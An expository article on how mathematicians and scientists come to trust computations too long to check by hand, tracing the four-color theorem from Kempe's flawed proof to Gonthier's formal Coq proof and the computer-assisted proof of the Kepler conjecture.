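# Trusting computations no one can check by hand: computer proofs, climate models and computed values

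## What makes a computation impossible to check by hand?

Some results in mathematics and science rest on computations so long that no person can follow every step. Examples include the proof of the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ, and projections of how warm the Earth will be in 2100. Mathematicians and scientists accept many such results, and governments act on some. Depending on the result, they rely on a second program that checks the first, a match with observations, the method's past successes, or the judgment of the people who built it. The same problem would arise for a conclusion about what is worth valuing if someone reached it by a procedure too long to follow.

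### Surveyability

A computation that no one can check by hand lacks what philosophers call surveyability. The word goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, but the present debate began in 1979, when the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote about the four-color theorem. He started from three features that people traditionally expect of a mathematical proof: it is convincing, surveyable and formalizable (as restated in Secco and Pereira, *Proofs Versus Experiments*, 2017). A convincing proof persuades even skeptics that the result is right (Calude, *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, 2001). A surveyable proof is one that a human reader can follow and check in full. A formalizable proof is one that someone could, at least in theory, rewrite as a formal proof.

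A formal proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One such rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A then B". Checking a line against the rules takes no insight, so a program can do it. Mathematicians rarely write this way, because spelling out every small step makes even an ordinary argument very long. Those who do use a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). In many proof assistants, a small core program called the kernel checks each logical step.

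A proof can have some of Tymoczko's features and lack others. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that anything proved in a proof assistant is formal by construction, but that people cannot read the great majority of formal proofs. It is less clear whether a proof that no one can survey can still convince. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, thinks the power to convince depends mostly on surveyability, since a reader who cannot check a proof can only take it on faith, perhaps on the authority of other mathematicians. Paulson describes a looser reading, on which acceptance by mathematicians is enough even if none of them can survey the proof. Tymoczko went further, concluding that an unsurveyable proof brings experiment into mathematics.

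Secco and Pereira find that Tymoczko sometimes uses "surveying" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They suggest borrowing the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between global surveyability (grasping why the steps, taken together, suffice) and local surveyability (being able to verify each step). Lamberov applies this distinction to the four-color theorem and finds that its proof is globally but not locally surveyable. Many people understand the plan of the proof, but nobody has personally checked every case. Catching errors depends on local surveyability, because a proof with a sound plan can still contain a mistake in a single case.

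Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, reads Wittgenstein as saying that a surveyable proof need not be short, easy or graspable all at once, so long as people can recognize and reproduce it. A 300-page argument that takes a specialist a year to work through is surveyable. A surveyable proof also need not explain much. Enayat notes that a proof can certify a conclusion without making clear why it holds, and that can happen in a short proof too.

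Proofs written by people can also be too long for one person to check. Baker (2020), in *Notes to Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Many mathematicians built its proof over several decades with no essential use of computers. The proof runs to thousands of pages across different journals, and effectively no single mathematician can survey it.

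### Why length is enough

An ordinary processor can perform a billion simple operations in about a second. A reader who checked one operation a second would need about 32 years without sleep, or 139 years working 2,000 hours a year. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) assumes a slower rate of about 1,000 inference steps an hour, and calls even that generous. At that rate, checking a billion steps would take 500 working years.

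Checking a computation by hand can take too long to be practical. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Wolfgang Haken, who proved the four-color theorem with Kenneth Appel, estimated that one of the larger configurations in the proof would take about 3,000 hours to work through by hand, or a year and a half of full-time labor. The proof has more than a thousand configurations, though many are smaller. Haken added that the hand version would be less reliable than the computer's.

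Human error also makes it hard to check a long computation by sharing out the work. A thousand readers could get through the billion one-second steps in about seven weeks. But if each misjudged only one step in ten thousand, the team would make 100,000 mistakes, and every reader would still depend on 999 others for nearly the whole result. Paulson suggests that people could gain some confidence in a huge proof by inspecting any small parts they choose. This would probably expose a fault that recurs throughout, but if only one of the billion steps is wrong, a reader who inspects a thousand at random has one chance in a million of finding it.

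Mathematicians sometimes find a shorter argument later, but logic does not guarantee that one exists. *Sums of Palindromes* (2017), which itself contains a computer-based proof, points out that for some easily stated results the shortest proof in a given axiom system is too long to verify in a lifetime of waking hours. Paulson gives the simpler example that the millionth digit of pi is 1, a mathematical fact that almost certainly has no simple proof.

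People can often shorten a checking program's work by having the computation produce a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simpler program confirm the answer without repeating the search for it. If a computer spends a month finding two numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number, the two numbers are the certificate, since multiplying them takes an instant. Certificates can themselves be enormous. Avigad describes a 200-terabyte proof for which the mathematicians published a 68-gigabyte certificate, with enough information for others to reproduce the whole proof. At one byte a second, a person would need about six million years to read the proof and more than two thousand to read the certificate, so only a machine can benefit from the reduction.

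Simulations raise a further difficulty because there may be no text to read. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) extend the idea of surveyability from proofs to computer simulations and distinguish two ways a person can fail to know the steps. The machine may produce and discard intermediate values too fast for anyone to access them, or it may store them all on a disk in a quantity nobody could check. Either failure produces what the philosopher Paul Humphreys named epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Whether a process is opaque to someone therefore depends partly on their expertise. Durán and Formanek argue that a program that only prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who understands the processor's circuits. They accept that most processes in computational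 science are opaque to human beings in general and will stay that way.

### Theorems, simulations and computed values

Unsurveyable computations produce results of different kinds, and what counts as a mistake depends on the kind.

A theorem with a computed part is one whose proof relies on a machine for some steps. In the four-color theorem, people argued that a finite list of configurations covers every possible map, and a computer checked each one. Such a result is correct if it follows from the axioms, which agreement with examples, however extensive, does not establish. Paulson notes that large calculations had long supported the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, but that nobody accepted them as a proof.

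A simulation's output is a number or pattern that a program derives from a simplified description of part of the world. For example, a climate model might calculate average warming by 2100 if emissions follow a given path. No simulation reproduces its subject exactly, so its output needs to be close enough for its purpose. People can often make an external check, which compares the result with something other than the procedure that produced it. A forecaster who predicts rain for Tuesday can check whether it rains that day.

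A computed value is a conclusion about what to value or do, produced by a specified procedure. For example, a program might start from a person's present concerns, work out what she would think after centuries of well-informed reflection, and output the conclusion that she should care more about wild animals. Such procedures exist as proposals. People broadly agree on what would make a theorem or a forecast wrong, but not on what would make a computed value wrong.

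### Where errors can enter

In all of these cases, an error can enter through the specification, the inputs, the method or model, the code, the hardware, or the interpretation of the output.

The specification is the exact statement of what a computation or proof should establish. A program can carry out its task perfectly and still answer the wrong question, for instance if its definition of a map leaves out some maps that people had in mind. In 2000, after producing a formal proof that part of a program was correct, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier faced the question of whether the statement of correctness was itself correct. *Digital Scientific Notations as a Human-Computer Interface in Computer-Aided Research* (2018) describes how software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether software conforms to its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification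 matches what people wanted.

Inputs are the data a computation starts from, such as a list of cases, a table of measured temperatures, or a record of what someone says she prefers. They are easy to overlook because they look like clerical work. Appel thought that a reader who had independently rerun a computer proof would then worry mostly that both reader and author had misread some of the input entries (the passage is in Secco and Pereira).

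The method or model is the reasoning that connects the computation to the question. In a proof by cases, it includes the argument that the list of cases is complete. In a simulation, it has several layers, which *A comprehensive high-order solver verification methodology for free fluid flows* (2017) describes for fluid flow. Scientists first describe the phenomenon with equations, which may leave out something important. They then replace the equations with a numerical version that a computer can handle, usually by dividing space and time into small pieces, which introduces another error. Rounding adds a little more. These errors accumulate in the final result even if the program contains no mistakes.

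Programming mistakes are another difficulty. *Reliability in the Face of Complexity*, an account of 25 years spent writing large physics programs, compares the length of a modern plasma simulation code to that of *Gone with the Wind*, and warns that an error equivalent to one misplaced comma in the novel can make the results worthless. The program may well still finish without reporting an error. Exhaustive testing is rarely possible. A program with sixty independent yes-or-no branches has about 10<sup>18</sup> paths through it, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 36 years.

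Programmers probably worry too little about hardware errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates, using data from Google's data centers, that about one chip in 1,000 has a manufacturing defect that produces wrong results while the program finishes normally and gives no sign of an error. Among processors known to have such defects, the median rate in tests was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every seven weeks of continuous running. The fault may not recur when someone repeats the same job on the same chip, so a second run that looks fine may not be informative, though one that disagrees with the first is.

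Finally, someone has to interpret the output. A search that ends without finding a counterexample may have covered every case, or it may have hit a time limit. A climate projection holds for an assumed path of emissions, but a newspaper may report it as an unconditional forecast. Similarly, readers can easily mistake "she would endorse this after long reflection" for "she endorses this".

Most checks cover only some of these places. Running the same program on another machine can expose a faulty chip, but it repeats every bug in the code. Writing a new program from scratch can expose those bugs, but if both programs use the same method and input table, they will share any errors in them. Checking a formal proof tests the reasoning very strongly, but people must still judge the specification. The right precautions for a formal proof also depend on the threat. The reference manual for Lean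 distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that exploit weaknesses in the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group.

Error-correcting codes in a computer's memory detect and repair corrupted data, but *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains that they do not address faults that arise inside the processor while it is calculating. One remedy is to compute certain sums in two different ways and compare the results. Rounding makes the two results differ slightly even on perfect hardware, so an engineer has to set a limit on the difference that is strict enough to catch real faults but loose enough to avoid false alarms.

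Comparing a computation's results with observations tests the inputs, the model, the code and the hardware all at once, which inspecting the program cannot do. But if the results don't match the observations, the comparison doesn't show which of these is at fault. The results can also match only because two errors cancel.

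## Why did mathematicians come to accept the four-color theorem?

The four-color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colors, provided each country is a single connected piece. Countries that touch only at a point may have the same color. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 after coloring the counties of England. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois produced a proof that depended on a computer (Wilson 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). Many mathematicians were uneasy about it. Their confidence grew over the next thirty years, as others found a simpler proof, wrote new programs to repeat its computations, and eventually checked the whole argument in a proof assistant.

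### Turning the problem into a finite list

Mathematicians usually replace the map with a graph. They put a point, called a vertex, inside each country and draw an edge between the vertices of any two neighboring countries. The task is to color the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same color. The number of edges at a vertex is its degree. Adding edges never makes coloring easier, so it is enough to prove the theorem for triangulations, which are drawings in which every face, including the outer one, has three edges.

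The proof works by contradiction. If the theorem were false, some triangulations would need a fifth color, and one of those, called a minimal counterexample, would have the fewest vertices. Four colors would suffice for any smaller triangulation.

The strategy is to show that no minimal counterexample can exist. It uses a list of configurations, which are small groups of vertices with given degrees and connections. A list is unavoidable if every minimal counterexample must contain at least one configuration on it. A configuration is reducible if no minimal counterexample can contain it, because any four-coloring of the smaller graph without it yields a four-coloring of the whole graph. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the theorem, since a minimal counterexample would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain.

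Euler's formula gives a first unavoidable list. In a drawing with V vertices, E edges and F faces, V − E + F = 2. Every face of a triangulation has three edges and every edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E. Putting F = 2E/3 into Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6. Adding up all the degrees counts each edge twice, once at each end, so the degrees sum to 2E, or 6V − 12. The sum of (6 − degree) over all vertices is therefore 6V − (6V − 12) = 12.

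Since the total, 12, is positive, at least one vertex must contribute a positive amount, so its degree is 5 or less. Single vertices of degree 5 or less therefore form an unavoidable list. In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published what he took to be a proof that all of them are reducible.

### Kempe's proof and its error

Kempe removed a vertex of low degree, colored the smaller graph that remained, and then tried to put the vertex back. If the vertex has three or fewer neighbors, they use at most three of the four colors, so at least one is left for it.

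Suppose the removed vertex has four neighbors, colored red to the north, blue to the east, green to the south and yellow to the west. The north neighbor and all the vertices connected to it by paths of only red and green vertices form what is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the coloring valid, because every vertex bordering the chain is blue or yellow. If the south neighbor is not in the chain, the swap turns the north neighbor green, and the removed vertex can be red. If the south neighbor is in the chain, a red and green path from north to south forms a closed loop with the removed vertex, separating east from west. The blue and yellow chain that starts at the east neighbor then cannot reach the west neighbor, so swapping its colors turns the east neighbor yellow, and the removed vertex can be blue.

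With five neighbors, Kempe needed up to two swaps. If the neighbors use all four colors, we can label them A to E in order around the vertex and name the colors so that A is blue, B red, C yellow, D green and E red. If the blue and yellow chain from A does not reach C, or the blue and green chain from A does not reach D, swapping the colors in that chain frees blue. Otherwise, a blue and yellow path joins A to C, and a blue and green path joins A to D. The first path separates B from D, so Kempe swapped red and green in B's chain, which turned B green. The second separates E from C, so he swapped red and yellow in E's chain, which turned E yellow. No neighbor was then red, so the removed vertex could be colored red.

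Either swap is legitimate alone, but doing both can fail. The two paths both contain blue vertices and can cross at one of them. Some green vertices of the second path may then lie on B's side of the first, and the swap in B's chain can turn them red. This breaks the second path, so E's red and yellow chain may now reach C. Swapping that chain then turns C red, so red is not free.

Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper appeared. He also showed that the sound part of the argument proves that five colors are enough. Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), notes that Peter Guthrie Tait published another flawed proof in 1880 and that Julius Petersen found the gap in 1891. Both arguments were short enough for any specialist to survey, and neither involved a machine, yet each stood for about a decade. This is some evidence that surveyability protects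 a proof only if readers examine the faulty step.

### Larger configurations

Kempe's method does work for vertices of degree 4 or less, so every vertex in a minimal counterexample has degree at least 5. To make his plan work, mathematicians had to replace the single vertex of degree 5 with a list of larger configurations.

In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four vertices of degree 5 is reducible. A ring of six vertices surrounds the diamond, and there are 31 ways to color the ring, not counting renamings of the colors. Sixteen of them extend directly to the vertices inside. For each of the other fifteen, Birkhoff showed that swapping colors along Kempe chains outside the diamond leads to a coloring that does extend. Heinrich Heesch, who worked on the problem from about 1935, later called a configuration D-reducible if such swaps alone are enough to prove it reducible. Some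 others are C-reducible, meaning the argument works after one replaces the configuration with something smaller.

The work grows quickly with the size of the ring. Wilson gives 31 colorings for a ring of six, 7,381 for a ring of eleven and 199,291 for a ring of fourteen. E. F. Moore of the University of Wisconsin constructed a map with no reducible configuration of ring size eleven or less, so any proof of this kind needs at least one reducible configuration with a ring of twelve or more.

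To show that a list is unavoidable, Heesch invented a method that Haken named discharging. An older result of Paul Wernicke shows how it works. Wernicke proved that a triangulation with no degree below 5 must contain a vertex of degree 5 next to a vertex of degree 5 or 6. Suppose one has no such pair, so every neighbor of a degree-5 vertex has degree 7 or more. Each vertex gets a charge of 6 minus its degree, which makes the total 12. Each degree-5 vertex starts with a charge of 1 and sends a fifth to each of its five neighbors, leaving it with zero. A degree-7 vertex starts with −1, so it would need at least six neighbors of degree 5 to end up positive. But its seven neighbors form a ring, so two of those six would be adjacent, contrary to the assumption. Vertices of higher degree start lower and cannot become positive either. Every vertex therefore ends with zero or less, which contradicts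 the total still being 12.

Longer lists need more elaborate rules for moving charge. In a lecture that Haken attended as a student in 1948, Heesch estimated that there might be ten thousand configurations to investigate. He had checked about five hundred, at roughly one a day.

Heesch's program also produced a false alarm. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the whole theorem would follow if a particular configuration with a ring of fourteen were D-reducible. Heesch recognized it from his list of D-reducible configurations, and rumors of a proof spread. Shimamoto still asked for a new check, which showed after 26 hours of computing that the configuration was not D-reducible. The proposed proof had depended on one wrong entry in Heesch's list, and repeating the computation was enough to reveal the error.

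### The proof of 1976

Appel and Haken spent most of their effort finding an unavoidable list whose members were likely to be reducible. They had used a program to experiment with discharging, but late in 1975 they found that the method needed structural changes. They carried out the final version by hand rather than rewrite the program from scratch. This version had 487 discharging rules and required them to examine about 10,000 neighborhoods of vertices with positive charge.

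Testing some 2,000 configurations for reducibility took about 1,200 hours of computer time. John Koch, a graduate student, wrote much of the method for testing C-reducibility. If a test had not succeeded after 90 minutes on one IBM machine, or 30 minutes on a faster one, Appel and Haken dropped the configuration and looked for others to replace it. They estimated that a person would need about five years of full-time work to check the output for one of the harder configurations. Their first list had 1,936 configurations. By removing repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones, they cut it to 1,482 in the version published in December 1977, and later to 1,405.

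Before the announcement, Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typographical, and she corrected all but fifty herself. Repairing the rest took five days. Haken thought this showed how stable the proof was. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, recalls Haken telling him that if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he could easily replace it with another. Lipton compares this to an engineer building a bridge stronger than it needs to be.

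The comparison seems fair for the list of configurations. Unlike Shimamoto's proof, this one could still hold if several configurations had to be dropped. But somebody would have to notice that a configuration was bad, and spare ones would not help if the mistake were in a general argument that applies to all of them.

Appel and Haken chose the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* partly so they could suggest referees able to find any error. Frank Allaire, who refereed the reducibility part, had better methods than theirs and was months away from completing his own proof. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging part. Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through it with him step by step, so the check was careful but hardly independent.

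Reactions to the proof were mixed. At a meeting in Toronto in August 1976, a packed hall gave Haken what one reporter called polite applause. Mathematicians there worried that the printouts might hide an error, and hoped for a much shorter proof. The head of one mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. Calude also quotes Paul Halmos's complaint that "we don't learn anything from the proof", and at a Royal Society meeting in 2004 Lipton heard several leading mathematicians argue that a proof should give insight. Better checking could not satisfy critics who wanted insight, and the philosophical dispute about such proofs has continued.

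Doubts about correctness came to focus on the part people had done by hand. Thomas quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche with thousands of individual verifications. They conceded that few mathematicians had read it in detail. Ulrich Schmidt, a German student, made the most thorough attempt to check it that Thomas knew of. In the year allowed for his master's thesis, he verified about 40 percent of the discharging part. He found a real mistake, which took Haken two weeks to correct.

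By the early 1980s, rumors had exaggerated the error Schmidt found into a fatal one. Appel and Haken responded in a 1986 article. In 1989 they published a corrected version of the whole proof as a 741-page book, *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable*, which printed the microfiche pages and added an appendix on configurations that wrap around and meet themselves inside a triangulation. Wilson reports that apart from the error Schmidt found, an error in one drawing and a few misprints, nobody has found a significant error in the proof. This is reassuring, though it would be more so if more people had checked.

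### A proof that others could check

In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994) give two reasons why many mathematicians still doubted Appel and Haken's proof. One part of it used a computer, and as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the other part. They found the second reason more disturbing, given the theorem's history of wrong proofs. In 1993 they tried to read the proof and soon gave up. Just to check reducibility, the less controversial part, they would have had to write a good deal of software and enter descriptions of some 1,400 graphs by hand. They decided it would be easier, and more fun, to make their own proof with the same general approach, and did so in a year.

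Their list has 633 configurations, and they needed only 32 discharging rules. They found that they could always find a reducible configuration within two steps of a vertex with positive charge. This let them avoid configurations that meet themselves, which had caused much of Appel and Haken's trouble.

They used a list of 633 configurations even though they had found an unavoidable list of 591, which they gave up partly because one of the methods behind it took too much computer time. A list of 609 would have needed C-reducibility in its general form, which they called "highly complicated and dangerous". Replacing part of a graph with something smaller can merge two adjacent vertices into a vertex joined to itself, which cannot be colored, and ruling this out in every case takes delicate reasoning. The 633 configurations need only a restricted kind of replacement that a person can easily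 check is safe, so the longer list meant more work for the computer but left less room for a subtle human mistake.

Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, later went further in this direction by using only D-reducible configurations, which don't need that safety check. But his list has 2,822 of them, some with rings of sixteen. His proof is simpler only for readers who worry more about the argument than about the amount of computation.

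Unlike Appel and Haken, Robertson and colleagues had a computer check part of the discharging argument, because they trusted it more than people with long and repetitive case-checking. They proved unavoidability by hand where the vertex with positive charge has degree at most 6 or at least 12. For degrees 7 to 11, they wrote about 13,000 lines in a formal language. Each line either splits a case in two, according to the degree of some nearby vertex, or closes a case because it is a copy of an earlier one, must contain a listed configuration, or cannot give the central vertex positive charge. A person can check any single line, though hardly all of them. A program could check them all in about 20 minutes on a workstation of the time, and the reducibility computation took about three hours.

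Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas put the programs and data for their proof on the internet, so anyone could inspect the code, change it or run it on another machine. Readers of Appel and Haken's papers had mostly had to take the computations as reported. But publishing code is only useful if someone examines it, and Thomas concedes that checking a program is much harder than checking a mathematical proof of the same length.

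Independent reprogramming was a stronger test. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, wrote his own programs for both computed parts in Pascal rather than C, the language of the originals. He ran them on two computers with different processors and found no discrepancies. Christopher Carl Heckman, a student of Thomas, wrote another program for the unavoidability part. A programming mistake, a faulty compiler or a defective chip would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in all of these runs. The programs also use only whole numbers, so rounding errors cannot arise.

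One remaining worry was the list of configurations, which the new programs shared with the old ones. The programs read the list from a computer file, while human readers saw drawings in an appendix, and nothing guaranteed that the two matched. Robertson and colleagues therefore made the file the definition of the list and treated the drawings as illustrations. One step still required readers to inspect the drawings for a certain property, so the team also had the programs check it.

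Another worry was the reasoning done outside the programs. To use a configuration, one must know how it and its surrounding ring fit into the larger triangulation, where vertices that are distinct in the ring may be the same vertex. For this, Robertson and colleagues relied on what they called a "folklore" theorem and left out its proof, which they described as straightforward but lengthy. They were probably right to do so, but reproducing their computations would not have tested the theorem.

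Later mathematicians have also reused parts of the proof, which gives some further assurance. Lipton thinks mathematicians come to believe a proof when they see others use it, generalize it and prove the result again. Tom Fowler, another student of Thomas, verified the reducibility computation and extended the method to prove a stronger theorem about how many colorings a graph has. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) uses 8,202 D-reducible configurations to color graphs faster, and also reports a computer check of one lemma's conditions for the configurations of Robertson and colleagues. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) proposes a test of reducibility that doesn't use Kempe chains, and applies related methods to Birkhoff's diamond. Such a test could confirm the reducibility part in a different way, but it starts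 from the same 633 configurations, so it would not show whether the list is unavoidable.

### Gonthier's formal proof

By this time the main remaining doubt was whether the programs, the mathematics and the connection between them were all correct. A draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) by the computer scientist John McCarthy had already proposed addressing this with a single run of a program and a computer-checked proof that the theorem is true if the program answers yes. McCarthy thought this might be feasible even then.

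Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. He explains in *Formal Proof* (2008) that rerunning the earlier programs could not detect programming errors, the most common cause of what people call computer error. He had started in 2000 by proving that part of the code from the 1990s proof was correct, but this didn't show that he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. He concluded that he could settle this only by formalizing the whole proof. If his statement about the code were wrong, the next step of the argument would not follow from it, and Coq would reject that step.

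For reducibility, Gonthier wrote a checking program inside Coq and proved a general lemma that whenever the program returns "true" for a configuration, that configuration is reducible. The proof for each of the 633 configurations then takes only a few lines, which apply the lemma and tell Coq to run the program. The computation behind those lines can be very large. Gonthier counts about 20 million cases for a ring of fourteen, and 137 of the configurations have rings of that size.

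This was the easiest part to formalize and took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory took a few years. Mathematicians who write about planar graphs often rely on pictures, or on facts that everyone in the field accepts, and Coq allows neither. Gonthier described maps in terms of permutations of a finite set and proved a version of the fact that a closed loop has an inside and an outside. He also replaced the step that had depended on the folklore theorem with a simpler comparison between a configuration and a triangulation, which his program carries out. He proved that under the stated conditions this comparison guarantees that the full configuration, with its ring, is present.

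The formal proof thus covered things that earlier checks had left to human judgment, including whether the programs were correct, the omitted mathematical steps and how the two computed parts fit together. Wilson says it is about sixty thousand lines long and thinks it allowed even the doubters to consider the problem solved. The case for the theorem was already strong by then, and Gonthier had begun mainly to see what a modern proof assistant could do. His article describes several improvements to the 1990s argument but no errors in it.

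Readers still had to judge whether Gonthier had proved the right theorem. At first he proved a theorem about permutations, and a skeptic would have had to work through technical definitions to see that it was about coloring maps. He therefore added a proof for regions of the ordinary plane. Its statement rests on about 40 lines of elementary topology and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. These lines define a region, a border and a corner, and a person has to read them and decide whether they describe maps as Guthrie meant them.

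Accepting the proof also means trusting Coq and the machine that runs it. Gonthier defends trust in a proof checker partly on empirical grounds. A program written for one theorem may run on only one set of inputs, but a checker processes many unrelated proofs, so its users have many more chances to notice errors.

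## What did a formal proof add to the Kepler conjecture?

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of three-dimensional space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Johannes Kepler proposed it in a booklet about snowflakes in 1611. In 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that relied on computers even more heavily than the proof of the four-color theorem. Hales's referees gave up after years of work without certifying the proof, so a formal proof had more to add than it did for the four-color theorem, where the case was already strong when Gonthier formalized it.

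### The proof of 1998

A ball's cell is made up of all the points closer to its center than to any other ball's center. In the pyramid, each ball fills about 74 percent of its cell, but a ball can fill more if its neighbors crowd around it so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller than the cells in the pyramid. So a proof can't consider each cell separately, as it can for equal disks in the plane. Regular dodecahedra don't fit together to fill space, so there must be wasted space near such a dense spot. A proof has to divide up space in a way that counts this waste against the dense spot.

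László Fejes Tóth proposed a division of this kind in 1953 and was the first to suggest using a computer. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that much of the work went into designing a good partition. The partition he and Ferguson used reduces the conjecture to a statement about a single ball and its close neighbors. If the conjecture were false, some small cluster of balls would violate a certain bound.

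The proof then represents each possible cluster as a planar graph, with a vertex for each neighboring ball and edges between balls that are close together. Hales worked out properties that the graph of any counterexample must have, and called graphs with those properties tame. A computer search produced a list of just over 5,000 tame graphs. The graph of any counterexample would have to be on this list, so it has much the same role as the unavoidable list in the four-color proof.

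Each tame graph shows which balls are close together but not exactly where they are. To rule out a graph, Hales and Ferguson had to show that no arrangement of balls with that graph satisfies all the conditions on a counterexample. Many of these conditions involve angles and volumes, which are hard to handle, so Hales and Ferguson replaced each such quantity with a variable and kept only linear conditions. For example, suppose x is at least 2 and x + x² is at most 3. If we write y for x², then y is at least 4 and x + y is at most 3. Once we have these linear conditions, we can see that they contradict each other without using the fact that y is the square of x.

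The proof needed about 100,000 of these linear problems and about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, which computers also checked. *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* describes the whole submission as 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of code, data and results.

### Proving an inequality with intervals

Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to prove inequalities by computer. Testing individual points can't prove an inequality, because it might fail somewhere between them. To add two ranges, a program adds the lower ends to get the new lower end and the upper ends to get the new upper end. To subtract [c, d] from [a, b], it takes a − d as the lower end and b − c as the upper end. Whenever it has to round, it rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so the range may get wider but always contains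 the true value.

Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. Both x² and x lie in [0, 1], so x² − x lies in [−1, 1] and the expression lies in [−0.7, 1.3]. This range is correct, but it doesn't prove the expression is positive because it includes negative numbers. The expression never falls below 0.05, its value at x = ½. The range is too wide because the method treats x² and x as if they could vary independently, allowing x² to be 0 while x is 1.

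Cutting [0, 1] into 32 equal pieces solves the problem. On a piece that starts at a, the lower bound is a² − (a + 1/32) + 0.3, which is the value of the expression at a, minus 1/32. The value at a is at least 0.05, so every lower bound is at least 0.05 − 0.03125 = 0.01875. The 32 short calculations cover every point from 0 to 1. Sixteen pieces would not be enough, because the piece starting at ½ would have a lower bound of −0.0125.

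The inequalities in the Kepler proof have up to six variables, because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron. Cutting six ranges into 32 pieces each would produce more than a billion boxes. Hales and Ferguson therefore used a sharper method that starts from the value and slope at the middle of a piece and bounds how much the slope can change. In the example, the piece from 0.25 to 0.5 has a value of about 0.066 and a slope of −0.25 at its midpoint. No point in the piece is more than 0.125 from the midpoint, and the expression can fall by at most 0.047 over that distance, so it stays above 0.018. This method works with four pieces instead of 32.

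The computed bounds depend on the program rounding in the right direction every time. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2010) report in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the original code changed the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places. Each change affects every calculation until the next change, so one misplaced instruction could invalidate a bound without any visible sign. Hales and Ferguson had some protection because they wrote separate programs and compared the results.

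### Certificates for linear programs

The linear problems are easier to check. A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, or whether any numbers satisfy the constraints. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example that includes the constraints x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5. Multiplying the second constraint by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels y and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is at most 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5.

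The multipliers 1 and 1.42, which mathematicians call a dual solution, are a certificate for the bound on x. Finding a dual solution for a large problem takes a complicated solver, but checking it only takes multiplication and addition. If the solver returns bad multipliers, the sum doesn't give the bound and the checker rejects it, so an error in the solver can't lead to a false theorem.

Solvers usually work with rounded numbers, so their multipliers may not cancel the variables exactly. For the formal proof, Alexey Solovyev wrote a procedure that adjusts the multipliers so that they do, and a proof assistant then checks the sums in whole-number arithmetic. Checking all 43,078 linear programs in the final version took about 15 hours. A certificate shows only that the constraints contradict each other, so the team also had to prove that each set of constraints followed from the geometry.

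### What the referees could and could not check

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the paper to twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. They had reason to be careful, because Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley had claimed a proof of the conjecture around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to parts of Hsiang's proof. In 2003 the panel reported that it was "99% certain" that Hales and Ferguson's proof was correct, but that it could not verify all the computer calculations.

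Hales writes that the review dragged on until the referees "became exhausted and quit". The editors' accounts are more measured but broadly agree. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, wrote to Hales that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. The length of the computation was probably not the only obstacle. MacPherson added that a clearer manuscript might have helped, though nobody could know. Hales and Ferguson had submitted a series of papers whose notation varied, and had declined to spend another year rewriting them.

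The full proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006, and Fejes Tóth and Lagarias (2006) called it a landmark result in their *Guest Editors' Foreword*. The editors, as quoted by Hales, Harrison and colleagues, wrote that most of the review took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The referees checked specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case tested". They came away with "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of the proof approach".

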